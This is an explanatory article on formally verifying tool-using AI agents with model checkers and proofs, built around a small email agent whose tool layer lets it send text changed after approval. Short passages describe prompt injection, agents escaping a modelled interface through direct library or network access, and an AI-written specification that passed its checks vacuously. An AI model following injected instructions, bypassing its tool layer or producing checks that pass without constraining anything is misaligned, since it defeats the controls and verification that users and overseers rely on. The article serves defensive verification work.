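# Model checking of tool-using AI agents: counterexample paths as tests, and the limits set by neural networks

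## How a model checker finds a bad sequence of tool calls

Model checking is an automatic way to find out whether a system can ever break a rule. An engineer writes a model of the system that is small and exact enough for a program to search, and states the rule in a form the program can test. The program, called a model checker, checks every situation the model can reach. If one of them breaks the rule, the checker prints the sequence of steps that leads there. Hardware and software companies use the method on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. Researchers have begun to use it on AI agents, which are programs in which a neural network, usually a large language model, calls software tools, for example to search a mailbox or send an email. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety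 of such agents, and identified model checking as the most common underlying algorithm.

Model checking suits agents because the harm often comes from the order of the tool calls. Rewriting an email is harmless, and so is sending one that a person has approved. But if the agent rewrites the email after the approval and then sends it, it sends text that the person hasn't approved.

Model checking dates from the early 1980s. Before that, formal verification mostly meant proving a program correct by hand, which worked only for small programs. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Queille and Sifakis in France, proposed searching the system's finite graph of states instead. They stated the rules in temporal logic, a notation for what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis recall in *Turing Lecture* that the early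 reaction was mostly confusion and disinterest. The three received the 2007 Turing Award for the work. When a rule failed, Clarke and Emerson's first checker did not print the path that broke it. Michael Browne added that feature to a checker called MCB in 1984, and Clarke remarks that some people now use model checking only to find these paths.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The neural network receives a text containing its instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. It responds with a message to the user or a structured request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, ordinary software runs the tool, appends the result to the text and queries the network again. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, this cycle repeats until the network stops requesting tools and produces a message for the user (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). One user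 request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the network "never runs anything on its own". It receives the format for calling each tool and the result of each call, but not the tool's code. An agent therefore has two parts. The neural network computes the *policy*, the function that picks the agent's next action from what the agent has seen so far. The *tool layer*, which Bolin calls the harness, is the ordinary software around the network that offers the tools, checks the calls, runs them and returns the results. Model checkers have long handled software like the tool layer, but the network is far too large to include in a model that a checker could search.

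That gap is a smaller problem than it seems, because an email leaves the machine only when the tool layer runs the send tool. A checker can therefore ignore how the policy chooses calls and try every call that the tool layer would accept. The formal model in *Containment Verification* (2026) takes this approach. Its actions are the ones that the AI can emit, and the proof covers every sequence of them, including any that a particular network produces.

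### States, paths and counterexamples

The object that a checker searches is a *transition system*. Merz, in *An introduction to model checking*, defines it as a tuple (Q, I, E, δ):

- Q is a set of states. A *state* is the value of every variable in the model at one moment.
- I ⊆ Q is the set of initial states.
- E is a set of action labels, such as "write" or "send".
- δ ⊆ Q × E × Q lists the permitted steps. If (q, e, q′) is in δ, action e can take the system from state q to state q′.

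δ often allows several steps from the same state. This is called a *nondeterministic choice*, and the checker tries every option without assigning probabilities to them. A *path* is a sequence of states and actions that starts at an initial state and follows only steps in δ. A state is *reachable* if some path leads to it.

A *safety rule* requires that some bad event never happens, and a finite sequence of steps is enough to show that it has been broken. For example, once a changed email has gone out, nothing later can make the run acceptable. A rule such as "every approved email eventually goes out" is a *liveness rule*. No finite path can refute it, because the email might still go out later, so a checker has to produce an infinite path. *Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Debbi, 2018) explains that such a path typically consists of a finite stem followed by a loop.

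The simplest safety rules are invariants: conditions on a single state that must hold in every reachable one. To check an invariant, the program visits the reachable states and looks at each. (Rules about the order of actions need a small extra state machine, a monitor automaton, that runs alongside the model.)

When a safety rule fails, the checker returns a path that breaks it, called a *counterexample*. A *witness* is a path returned to show that something is possible, whether or not it is wanted. The same search produces both. *Model-Checking Safety Properties*, a tutorial that builds a small checker from scratch, applies it to the old puzzle of measuring out four gallons with a three-gallon jug and a five-gallon jug. The checker tests the rule that no jug ever holds four gallons. It finds that the rule fails and prints the pouring steps that break it, which are the solution to the puzzle.

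### A small email agent

An example agent can take three actions: write an email, ask a person to approve it, and send it. Four true-or-false variables describe its situation. *Draft* is true when a text exists, *approved* when the tool layer holds an approval, *changed* when the text has changed since the person approved it, and *sent* when the email has gone out. All four start false.

- **Write** sets draft to true. If approved is already true, it also sets changed to true.
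- **Approve** needs a draft. It sets approved to true and changed to false.
- **Send** needs approved to be true, and checks nothing else. It sets sent to true and ends the run.

The safety rule is that changed text never goes out: changed and sent are never true together.

The model omits the text of the email, so every rewrite after approval counts as a change, even one that only fixes a comma. It also needs no action for a refused approval, because a refusal leaves all four variables as they were. The tool layer in this example does not track the variable `changed`, so the engineer adds it to the model because the rule cannot be stated without it.

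### The search by hand

Four true-or-false variables have 2⁴ = 16 combinations of values. Each further variable doubles the number, and this growth is called state explosion. In four of the 16 combinations, changed and sent are both true, but these matter only if a path leads to them.

Breadth-first search keeps a queue of states to examine and a record of states it has already seen. Both start with only the initial state. The search repeatedly takes the state at the front of the queue, tests the rule on it, and tries every permitted action. It adds each new state this produces to the record and to the back of the queue. With each new state, it also stores the action that led there and the *parent*, the state in which that action was taken.

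The search for the email agent starts in S0, where all variables are false. The only possible action is to write, which leads to S1, where a draft exists. In S1, writing again changes nothing, and approving leads to S2. Three actions are possible in S2. Approving again changes nothing, writing leads to S3, where the text has changed since it was approved, and sending leads to S4, where the approved text has been sent. In S3, writing leads back to S3 and approving again leads back to S2, both of which the search has already reached. Sending is also possible in S3, because the approved variable is still true, and it leads to S5. The search next takes S4 from the queue. The run has ended in that state, and the rule holds. The search then takes S5, where all four variables are true and the rule is broken.

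| State | Variables that are true | Steps from start | Parent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | none | 0 | none | none |
| S1 | draft | 1 | S0 | write |
| S2 | draft, approved | 2 | S1 | approve |
| S3 | draft, approved, changed | 3 | S2 | write |
| S4 | draft, approved, sent | 3 | S2 | send |
| S5 | draft, approved, changed, sent | 4 | S3 | send |

Six of the sixteen combinations are reachable, and of these, only S5 breaks the rule. Of the ten unreachable combinations, seven have no draft but have at least one other condition true, and three have an unapproved draft that has been sent, changed "since approval", or both.

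The parent column gives the counterexample. S5 came from S3 by sending, S3 from S2 by writing, S2 from S1 by approving, and S1 from S0 by writing. In forward order, the path is *write, approve, write, send*. The tutorial's checker recovers its paths in the same way, using one table that maps each state to its predecessor and also records which states have been seen. However, it labels every step after the first "Next" and leaves finer labels as an exercise for the reader. For an agent, the action names are the valuable part because they are the tool calls needed to reproduce the failure.

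Real checkers differ in small but noticeable ways. TLC, a checker for the specification language TLA+, tests each state against the rule as soon as it generates that state, so it would report S5 while still working on S3. TLC also reports any state with no next step as a deadlock (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999, *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*). It would therefore report S4, although S4 is an acceptable final state. The engineer can switch that check off or give finished states a step that changes nothing. Merz uses such steps to meet the formal requirement that every state have a successor.

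*A Systematic Literature Review on Counterexample Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2021) points out that a counterexample shows the symptom of a fault, and someone still has to find the fault itself. In the email agent, the rule breaks at the last step, when the email goes out. The mistake could be in that step, if the send tool checks too little, or in the step before, if the write tool leaves an old approval standing, and the path doesn't show which.

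### Why the first path found is a shortest one

Breadth-first search examines states in order of their distance from the start. It first examines the initial state, at distance 0, and adds the states at distance 1 to the queue. New states join at the back, so the search examines every state at distance 1 before any at distance 2, and the same holds at every later distance. Suppose the shortest path to a state has k + 1 steps. The previous state on that path is at distance k, so the search discovers the new state no later than when it examines the previous one. It cannot have discovered the new state from a state at a distance less than k, because then a shorter path would exist. The search therefore first reaches each state by a shortest path, and the parent links record that path. For the email agent, this means no sequence of three calls can send changed text.

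The alternative, depth-first search, follows one path as far as it goes before it backs up. It needs no parent links, since its stack of pending states can hold the current path, but the path it returns may be longer than necessary. Kaleeswaran and colleagues list length among the reasons engineers struggle to read counterexamples, along with states and variables irrelevant to the error. A short path also takes less work to replay against the real agent. In practice, Yu and colleagues guarantee a shortest path from TLC only when a single worker thread searches, because several threads at once can discover states out of order.

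### Repairing the agent and searching again

Suppose the engineer decides that the fault is in the write tool and changes the tool so that it clears the approval flag. Write now sets draft to true and approved to false. It no longer sets changed, because that flag records whether the text has changed since it was approved, and a rewrite now cancels any approval.

The new search starts at S0, where writing leads to S1. From S1, writing leads back to S1 and approving leads to S2. From S2, approving leads back to S2, writing now leads back to S1, and sending leads to S4. The run ends at S4, and the queue is empty. Four states remain reachable, and changed and sent are not both true in any of them.

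There would be a fifth state if the write tool set changed to true before clearing the approval. In that state, there would be a draft, no approval, and changed would be true. Sending would be impossible there, and a new approval would lead back to S2, so the rule would still hold.

A tool layer that never sent anything would also satisfy the safety rule, but it would be useless, so it is worth asking the checker for a witness, a path in which something is sent. If the engineer gives the repaired model the rule that nothing is ever sent, the checker returns the counterexample *write, approve, send*, which shows that the agent can still do its job.

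If the search empties the queue without finding a violation, this proves that no path of any length breaks the rule, because a path passes only through reachable states and the search has examined all of them. The repaired agent has infinitely many possible paths, since it can write and ask for approval any number of times before it sends, but those paths pass through only four states.

The proof holds only for the model. Suppose the real tool layer has a second tool that edits the subject line, and its programmer forgot to have it clear the approval after an edit. The model lacks this tool, so the proof still succeeds, but the real system can send emails that were changed after approval. The lecture slides *Quest for correctness* describe this kind of verification as "only as good as the model of the system". Conversely, Merz warns that a reported violation may come from an inaccurate model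 when the system itself is sound.

The engineer's limits on the search narrow the proof further. *TraceFix* (2026) applies TLC to protocols that several agents use to coordinate through locks and messages. TLC tries every order in which the agents' steps can interleave, but only up to a fixed length for each message queue. *TraceFix* treats any path that would exceed this length as a violation, so that the search doesn't leave out part of the system unnoticed.

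### How this differs from running the agent many times

The more familiar way to look for the flaw is to run the agent repeatedly and watch whether it sends a changed email. How well that works depends on what picks the actions. If a test program chose among the permitted actions at random, with equal chances, until each run ended in a send, it would break the rule in one run out of three. A dozen runs would then almost certainly expose the flaw without a model checker.

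A trained network's choices depend on its instructions, which may require it to seek a new approval after every change, and it may nearly always comply. Suppose it fails to do so in one run in a thousand. The chance that a thousand independent runs all miss the failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37 percent, and it takes about 3,000 runs to bring that chance down to 5 percent. These figures also assume that the test tasks resemble the real ones. An incoming message that tells the agent to alter an approved draft may never appear in testing but arrive every day once the agent is in use. The checker tries both writing and sending in S2, so it finds the bad path after six states, however rarely the network would take it.

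In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) compare breadth-first search with random testing. Their tool extracts the graph of steps from agents written in four common programming frameworks and searches it for violations of 15 rules. They ran it on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, and generated ten random traces of each for comparison. The search found every violation that appeared in the traces. It also found one that all ten traces of its workflow had missed, in which an agent could draft an email without the human review that should follow. This single case shows that a search can find a violation that a small number of random traces misses, but not how often that happens. The search also assumes that the agent can take every conditional branch, which can produce false alarms, and the researchers did not measure how many.

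Unlike the search, runs of the real agent exercise the actual network and tool layer, including the forgotten subject-line tool, and give some idea of how often a failure occurs. The counterexample *write, approve, write, send* shows that the modelled tool layer would let a changed email out, but it is no evidence that the present network will ever request that sequence. If the network always sought fresh approval after changing an email, the flaw would not appear in any run until someone replaced the network with one that sometimes skipped this step.

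## Building the model with the AI's choices left open

The model of the email agent replaces the policy with a nondeterministic choice over the available actions and represents only the tool layer in detail. This is the main way to check an agent whose neural network is too large to model.

In program verification, to *havoc* a variable is to give it an arbitrary value of its type, so that a proof about the code that follows has to hold for every value. Engineers use this for parts of a program whose code they can't see or don't trust. *Havoc semantics* treats the network as such a part. The network can produce any text, but the tool layer accepts only *typed actions*, each of which is a tool name with arguments of fixed types. The open choice therefore ranges only over typed actions.

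### What the open choice proves

Let P be the set of all paths in the model, and let P_π be the paths that can occur when a particular policy π picks the actions. The checker tries every action the policy can pick, so P_π ⊆ P. If no path in P breaks the safety rule, no path in P_π does either. As long as the model covers everything the tool layer can do, this holds for the present network, any network that replaces it, and a network that an attacker has misled.

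A violating path in P does not imply that P_π has one, because the path may lie outside P_π. For example, P_π excludes *write, approve, write, send* if the network always seeks fresh approval after a change.

A policy can be treated as a function even though language models usually pick their words with some randomness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal account of agents and their conversations, does this with an answer book that fixes the model's replies in advance. The book determines the output and the trace of the run, and the randomness lies only in which book is drawn. A safety rule that holds for every possible book holds for whichever one is drawn, so the checker does not need probabilities.

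### Containment verification

Royce Moon and Lav Varshney turn this idea into a theorem in *Containment Verification*. They describe an agent framework, their term for the tool layer, as a labelled transition system (S, A, E, s⁰, →). S is the set of states, and s⁰ is the initial state. A is the set of typed actions the AI can emit, and E is the set of *boundary events*, effects that leave the framework, such as reading a file. A step s –a/e→ s′ means that action a, taken in state s, may produce event e and lead to state s′.

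Every action must have at least one outcome in every state, so the tool layer needs a response even to a forbidden action. A refusal counts as an event with no effect. In the email agent, a request to send without an approval would produce a refusal and leave the four variables unchanged.

The havoc traces of a system T are all the runs that arise when the actions are arbitrary:

Tr^H(T) = {(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ) for i ≥ 0 : s₀ = s⁰, aᵢ ∈ A, and sᵢ –aᵢ/eᵢ→ sᵢ₊₁ for every i}

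A safety rule is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on single steps. For the email agent, Π fails when e is an outgoing email and `changed` is true in s.

The theorem relates two such systems with the same actions. T_M is an abstract specification with the rule Π_M, and T_I is a model of how the framework operates, with the rule Π_I. The second *refines* the first if there is a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events that meet three conditions:

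- **R1.** The two initial states are related by R.
- **R2.** Whenever two states are related and T_I can take a step from its state, T_M can take a step with the same action from its own. The two events are related by Q, and the two resulting states by R.
- **R3.** For every such pair of steps, if the step of T_M satisfies Π_M, the step of T_I satisfies Π_I.

By the soundness theorem, if every step of every havoc trace of T_M satisfies Π_M, and T_I refines T_M, then every step of T_I satisfies Π_I, whatever function from history to next action represents the AI.

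The proof follows a run of T_I from its start. By R1, the two systems begin in related states. By R2, for each step of T_I, T_M has a step with the same action, and these steps form a run of T_M. That run is one of the havoc traces, so all its steps satisfy Π_M, and by R3 the result also holds for T_I. The proof does not depend on how the actions are produced.

### Proof by induction instead of search

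Moon and Varshney carried out the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represent the AI as a method without a body that returns a value of type Action, so the proof must hold for every such value. The proof is deductive. Dafny checks that a condition holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves it, without listing the reachable states.

The repaired email agent, in which writing after an approval sets changed to true and then clears the approval, shows the difference. The safety rule, that changed and sent are never both true, is too weak for induction on its own. A state in which the text is approved, changed and not yet sent satisfies the rule, but a single send from there would break it. The engineer has to strengthen the rule by adding that approved and changed are never both true. Each tool then needs one short argument. Writing clears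 approved and approving clears changed, so neither leaves both true. Sending requires approved, so changed must be false, and the email that goes out is the approved one.

These three arguments would not get longer if the model stored the full text of the email, even though the number of states would then be unlimited. However, somebody has to find the stronger condition, and a failed proof gives the engineer a step that Dafny could not verify, which may indicate a flaw, an error in the model or just a missing hint. A model checker instead returns a path of tool calls, which is what a tester needs. Both methods let the AI's action take any value in its type, so an engineer can move a model built this way from one to the other.

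### What the PocketFlow proof covers

Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a framework of about a hundred lines of code that represents an agent as a graph of nodes joined by labelled edges. Their version has four kinds of action and a policy that lets the agent read files only under a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny compiles the verified code to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled program recorded only permitted events.

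This policy doesn't restrict the order of calls. If write, approve and send were all on the approved list, an agent could change a text after its approval and then send it without violating any of the three parts. The theorem would cover a rule about stale approvals, since Π may refer to the state, but someone has to write that rule.

The guarantee applies to the deployed agent only if every outside effect available to the agent passes through the modelled interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*. A direct call to a Python library, ambient network access or a bug in the operating system would bypass that interface, so they recommend running the framework inside a sandbox. Their state machine also leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults, and the theorem cannot cover properties such as truthfulness, which depend on what a text means.

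Much of the paper concerns who writes the specification. Moon and Varshney had two of Anthropic's Claude models write it in a seven-phase pipeline. The step that wrote the safety property had no access to the framework's code, so it could not just restate what the code did. Each result then had to parse and type-check, and the proof had to fail both when most of its content was removed and when a plausible error was inserted in it.

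The evaluation covered four runs on two small agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents. Dafny accepted every final proof, usually in about two seconds for each path through the graph, and each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. The most useful result was a failure in a comparison run on the document agent, in which the model had access to the code. The property template had a list of tool calls but no list of documents read. The model left the list of tool calls empty throughout, so the rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was true because there were no calls to check, and the specification passed all three tests without constraining anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list can become non-empty, which serves the same purpose as generating a witness with a model checker.

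The experiments show that such a proof is feasible for a very small framework. It is not yet known whether the method scales to a framework with dozens of action types, which is the proposed next test.

### Choosing the tools

An engineer who builds a model for a checker has to make four decisions, starting with which tools to include. Effect exclusivity requires the model to include every tool that can cause the bad event or change a variable that the rule or the tool layer's checks depend on. For the email agent, these tools include the subject-line editor from the earlier example and any calendar tool that mails invitations. The engineer can omit a web search without losing a path, because it leaves all four variables unchanged.

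The same search tool might matter under a different rule. If private data must not leave the company, the model should include every tool that reads private data. It should also include web search, because a query sends text to an outside server.

General-purpose tools cause the most problems. A tool that runs any shell command can send an email by itself, so an accurate model must let that one action do almost anything, and the checker will report a violation after a single step. Moon and Varshney reach the same conclusion about their proofs, whose guarantees weaken as the interface widens. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) consider only agents built for one task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent with a wide scope.

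The tool by Xavier and colleagues can extract this part of the model automatically if a framework stores the agent's workflow as a graph.

### Reducing text to a few classes

A call to a send tool may contain a recipient, a subject and a body, each of which can take a practically unlimited number of values. For a checker that enumerates states, the engineer must group these values into a few classes. Two values can go in the same class if neither the rule nor any check in the tool layer distinguishes them. For PocketFlow's policy, two classes of file path would be enough, those inside the workspace and those outside it.

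The first model of the email agent goes further and gives send no arguments. This is correct if the send tool always transmits the stored draft. If the network instead passes the email's text with the call, the model needs two actions, *send the approved text* and *send some other text*, and the tool layer accepts both as long as an approval exists. The path *write, approve, send other text* then breaks the rule in three calls, without a second use of the write tool. Clearing the approval in the write tool would not block this path, but an engineer who had left the text argument out of the model would have proved the repaired agent safe.

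The real software must also sort values into the classes correctly. The PocketFlow proof establishes that every recorded file path starts with the name of the workspace folder. But a path can start with that name and then lead out of the folder through "..". Unless the software resolves such paths first, the class of paths that start with the folder's name will include some that open files outside it.

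Some rules seem to depend on what a text means. Doshi and colleagues give the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to a colleague. Detecting this from the wording would require another language model, which could also fail. They instead classify data by origin. All details of an event are private from anyone not attending it, and anything derived from private data is at least as private.

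They built a model of the agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches all runs up to a chosen length. Each message has a label for confidentiality and one for integrity. Without a policy on data flows, the analyser quickly found runs in which private data reached an outside email. With the policies added, it found none within that length, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. This was a small demonstration, and the researchers had yet to build the software that would enforce the policies. The result also depends on tools labelling their data truthfully. Labels based on origin also block harmless messages, because everything derived from a private event counts as private until the user declassifies it.

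### Leaving tool results open

Tools are the other source of uncertainty. In a simple model, each call does what its name suggests, but real tools often don't. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 158 command-line calls that prompt for input before they act, with nobody there to answer. With the program's input closed, 18 of 156 returned the success code without performing the requested action. The delete command in its cautious mode, for example, left the files in place. Another 12 went ahead without the confirmation they normally require, and one of these created a security key with an empty passphrase. With a terminal open but nobody typing, 123 of 125 hung. The study covered only commands that prompt for input, so these rates don't apply to tool calls in general. But seven of the eight agent harnesses it examined close the input when no terminal is attached.

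The remedy is to make the result of a call nondeterministic too. A tool may do its job and report success, report success without having done it, fail, or never return. For the email agent, the main concern is the approval tool. If it prompts for approval on a closed input and treats a missing reply as consent, the tool layer records an approval that no person gave. To cover this case, the model needs separate variables for the recorded approval and the person's actual consent. The checker can then find that *write, approve, send* violates the rule that no email is sent without consent.

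Other inputs can also be left open. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) combines language-model replies, random numbers, human decisions, clock times and the order in which several agents take turns into a single sequence of open answers.

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an incoming email, and the network follows them. This adds no new sequence of calls, because the model already lets the network take any action after any result. The model needs extending only if an attacker can forge a result that the tool layer itself interprets, such as a status code or a data label. The model must then include the forged value among the possible results.

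An engineer who finds full havoc too pessimistic can assume more about the network. In the threat model of *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the network follows a plan but may depart from it to follow any instruction in content it has read. It may also compute the arguments of its calls from everything in the agent's memory, including secrets. The model also covers designs in which the planning network never receives untrusted text and a second, quarantined network answers questions about that text. In these designs, an injection can corrupt an answer but cannot determine the next call. Such assumptions remove many false alarms, but the proof then depends on the network behaving as assumed. This threat model, for example, excludes networks that follow or ignore an injected instruction depending on a secret.

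### How much memory to keep

A language model bases each choice on a long text that grows with every call. The model being checked can omit this text because the checker tries every action in every state, so recording what the network has read would not change the options. Omitting it is the largest saving that havoc semantics brings.

The model has to keep any variable that the tool layer checks when it accepts or refuses a call, such as the approved flag, and any variable that the rule refers to, such as changed. A rule about private data may need only one more variable, which becomes true when the agent first reads something private. One policy that Doshi and colleagues suggest works this way, blocking all emails once the agent has listed the user's events.

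A model that keeps too little detail can leave out real paths. Suppose the agent can hold two drafts, and the tool layer stores a single approval without recording which draft it belongs to. The agent could write both drafts, get approval for the first and send the second. A model with room for only one draft leaves out this path. Two drafts are enough to expose this mistake, but showing how many are enough to expose every possible mistake requires a separate argument about the software.

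### Merging states: a hidden flaw and a false alarm

Each of these decisions is an abstraction because it merges many real states into one. The proof depends on which steps the merged state keeps. The original, flawed email agent can illustrate both ways of getting this wrong.

Suppose the engineer wants fewer variables and replaces *approved* and *changed* with a single one, *cleared*, which is true when a person has approved the current text. The rule becomes that nothing goes out unless it is cleared. S1, where a draft has no approval, and S3, where a draft has an approval that no longer matches the text, become one state because both have a draft that is not cleared. But the real tool layer blocks sending in S1 and allows it in S3.

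If the engineer models the intended behaviour, in which sending requires a cleared text, the merged state has no send step. The checker then finds four reachable states and no violation, because the model omits the flawed step from S3 to S5. The model would still be a good specification. Condition R2 of the refinement would then fail at the missing step, because the real tool layer sends an email in S3 and the specification has no matching send.

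If the engineer instead gives the merged state every step that either S1 or S3 has, sending becomes possible as soon as a draft exists, and the checker returns the path *write, send*. The real tool layer would reject that send because no approval exists. A path that breaks the rule in the model but cannot occur in the real system is called a *spurious counterexample*. This one is shorter than the real violation, so a breadth-first search reports it first.

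| Steps kept in the merged state | Result of the search | Real system |
|---|---|---|
| Only those the programmer intended | No violation | *write, approve, write, send* breaks the rule |
| All steps of S1 and S3 | *write, send* breaks the rule | The tool layer refuses this send |

The second error is safer. If a merged state keeps every step of each of its members, every real path has a counterpart in the smaller model, found by replacing each state with the merged state that contains it. A merged state must also count as bad if any of its members is bad. Under these two conditions, a search that finds no bad state proves the rule for the larger system as well. The drawback is time spent on false alarms, which can be removed by splitting the merged state again, here by restoring the two original variables.

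The counterexample *write, send* is spurious because the tool layer would refuse it whatever the network did. The path *write, approve, write, send* is not spurious, even if the network never chooses it, because the tool layer would carry it out if any network did.

### Agents written as state machines

Some developers avoid most of this modelling work by building the agent as a state machine from the start. *HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) does this for *skills*, documents that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of task. Normally the network reads the whole document and decides at each step what to do next. HEXIS uses a language model once, in advance, to compile the document into an extended finite state machine (a state machine with variables). Ordinary software then runs the machine.

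Each working state has one operation and lists of the variables it may read and write. In some states the operation is a fixed tool call. In others the network receives a short instruction and the values of the readable variables, and fills in the writable ones. In a *judge* state, the network can write only one label from a fixed set. After the operation, the software checks the outgoing transitions in order and takes the first whose condition is true. The network no longer chooses the next tool call directly, but influences the path through the values it writes.

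This makes the open choice much smaller. In the machine for a set of mathematics problems, one judge compares the saved answer file with the chosen answer and writes one of three labels: pass, wrong content or abstention. A checker therefore needs three branches at that point. The four machines that WorldBuilder013 and Li report have 12 to 17 states and 19 to 35 transitions.

Their compiler checks such a graph before accepting it. To test that operation o₁ always comes before o₂, it deletes every state that performs o₁ and looks for a state performing o₂ that is still reachable from the start. If it finds none, the order holds on every path. The check treats every transition as open, whatever its condition. As with havoc semantics, a pass therefore covers every run of the machine, but a failure may be a false alarm.

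Checking only that approval comes before sending would miss the flaw in the email agent. Suppose a state machine goes from writing to approval, then optionally to revision, and then to sending. Deleting the approval state makes sending unreachable, so approval always comes before sending. But the agent can still revise the text after approval and send it without new approval. The rule must require approval since the last change, not just at some earlier point.

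The machine also leaves the content of the variables open. In the mathematics machine, the network writes a complete shell command into a variable, and the next state executes it. The graph fixes when the command runs but does not limit what the command does.

WorldBuilder013 and Li tested task success and compliance with checkable requirements such as output format and tool use, but not safety. Across four benchmarks and four language models, the machines beat an agent that reads the skill itself in 15 of 16 settings, by 16.2 percentage points on average. With one of the models, they also gave the network the compiled machine as text and had it follow the transitions itself. On average, success was 16.8 points lower and full compliance 28.0 points lower than when software ran the machine. So the gain comes largely from having software make the control decisions instead of the network.

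In 2 of 280 runs, the machine failed to continue and the agent went back to interpreting the whole skill freely. Two runs barely change a success rate, but a checker has to include the fallback as a state in which the network may again call any tool, and a rule that depends on the machine's structure can fail in that state.

Dantas and colleagues also list AgentVerify, a 2026 proposal that embeds the language model as a nondeterministic oracle in a finite state machine and checks the machine against temporal-logic rules. They rate it at high risk of bias, a category that includes early work with limited evaluation in a single domain. AgentVerify was evaluated on 15 synthetic scenarios, and its most accurate variant analysed complete recordings of runs. This tests how well it recognises violations that have already occurred, but not how well it searches through actions the network could have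 taken and did not.

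## Writing the safety rules the checker will test

A model checker tests only the rule it receives, so a faulty agent can pass if the rule is badly worded. So far, the email agent's rule has been that *changed* and *sent* are never both true. This wording needs the extra variable *changed*, which the engineer has to update correctly in every tool. The rule is often easier to state as an order of actions, in which every send follows an approval with no write in between. The checker can then track the order itself.

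### Linear temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a notation for the order of events along a path. A formula is true or false at each position of the path, and the path satisfies the formula if it is true at the first position. The formula "send" is true wherever the action is a send. Besides ¬ (not) and → (if, then), the rules for the email agent need four operators:

- **G φ** (always): φ holds now and at every later position.
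- **F φ** (eventually): φ holds now or at some later position.
- **O φ** (once): φ holds now or held at some earlier position.
- **φ S ψ** (since): ψ holds now or held at some earlier position, and φ has held at every position after that one, up to and including now.

In this notation, the rule for the email agent is

G(send → (¬write S approve)).

The path *write, approve, write, send* breaks the rule. Its fourth action is a send, so "¬write S approve" has to hold there, but the formula is false because a write follows the only approval.

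Basic LTL has only future operators, but approval rules concern what happened before the send. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system of machine-checked guardrails for agents, therefore builds its rule language on the past operators PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE, each with a time window. It defines them by reading the agent's history backwards from the newest event, which turns "once" into "eventually" and "since" into "until". The email rule then means that, going back from a send, no write may appear until an approval does.

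### The monitor automaton

To test such a rule, the checker needs a *monitor automaton*, a small state machine that reads the actions one by one and enters a bad state when a path breaks the rule. The since operator determines what this machine has to remember. Whether "¬write S approve" holds now depends only on the current action and on whether the formula held one step earlier:

holds now = approve, or (¬write and held before).

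The monitor therefore needs to store only one true-or-false value. It is *open* while the value is true and *closed* while it is false. It starts closed because there has been no approval yet. A send while it is closed moves it permanently to the *bad* state.

| Monitor state | After write | After approve | After send |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | open | bad |
| open | closed | open | open |
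| bad | bad | bad | bad |

### Combining the monitor with the email agent

The monitor now records whether a write came after the approval, so the model no longer needs the variable *changed*. The model's other three variables give four reachable states: *empty*, *drafted* (a text exists), *approved* (the tool layer also holds an approval) and *sent*. In the faulty agent, a write in the *approved* state leaves the model in that state, because the tool layer keeps the old approval.

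The checker runs the model and the monitor side by side. A state of this combined system, the *product*, is a pair (q, m) of a model state and a monitor state. If action e can take the model from q to q′, and the table above moves the monitor from m to m′ on e, then e can take the product from (q, m) to (q′, m′). The monitor never blocks an action, so the product has the same paths as the model.

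The search starts at (empty, closed) and finds these steps:

| Pair | write | approve | send |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty, closed) | (drafted, closed) | not possible | not possible |
| (drafted, closed) | no change | (approved, open) | not possible |
| (approved, open) | (approved, closed) | no change | (sent, open) |
| (approved, closed) | no change | (approved, open) | (sent, bad) |

The run ends in (sent, open) and (sent, bad). Only (sent, bad) breaks the rule, and tracing the parent links back from it gives the same path as before, *write, approve, write, send*. The six reachable pairs match the six states of the earlier search one for one. The flaw is the mismatch in (approved, closed), where the tool layer still holds an approval that the monitor no longer treats as valid.

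In the repaired agent, writing clears the approval, so a write leads from (approved, open) back to (drafted, closed). The search then finds four pairs, none of them bad.

The rule can also be written as the regular expression (write | approve send\*)\*, a pattern that describes the permitted sequences. The bar means "or" and the star means "any number of times, including none". With only three actions, a permitted send always comes directly after an approval or another send. *Sapien* (2026), a rule engine for agents, uses an extended form of such patterns. It permits a tool call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, could begin a permitted sequence. Its patterns can also store values and compare them later, so a rule can require the agent to send the same draft that was approved. In some rules, a language model judges whether a condition holds, and a checker would have to treat either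 judgement as possible, as it would with any other network output.

### Three wordings of one requirement

Suppose a company's handbook only requires that "emails need approval". An engineer could read this in at least three ways:

- **Approval at some earlier time:** G(send → O approve)
- **Approval since the last write:** G(send → (¬write S approve))
- **Approval at some later time:** G(send → F approve)

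Three short paths are enough to tell them apart.

| Path | Acceptable? | Earlier | Since last write | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| write, approve, send | yes | allows | allows | rejects |
| write, approve, write, send | no | allows | rejects | rejects |
| write, send, approve | no | rejects | rejects | allows |

The faulty agent passes the "earlier" rule. Its send tool requires the approved flag, and only an approval sets that flag, so some approval comes before every send. The checker searches every reachable state and finds no violation, although the agent can send text that nobody approved. The monitor for this rule differs from the correct one in a single entry, which keeps the monitor in the open state after a write.

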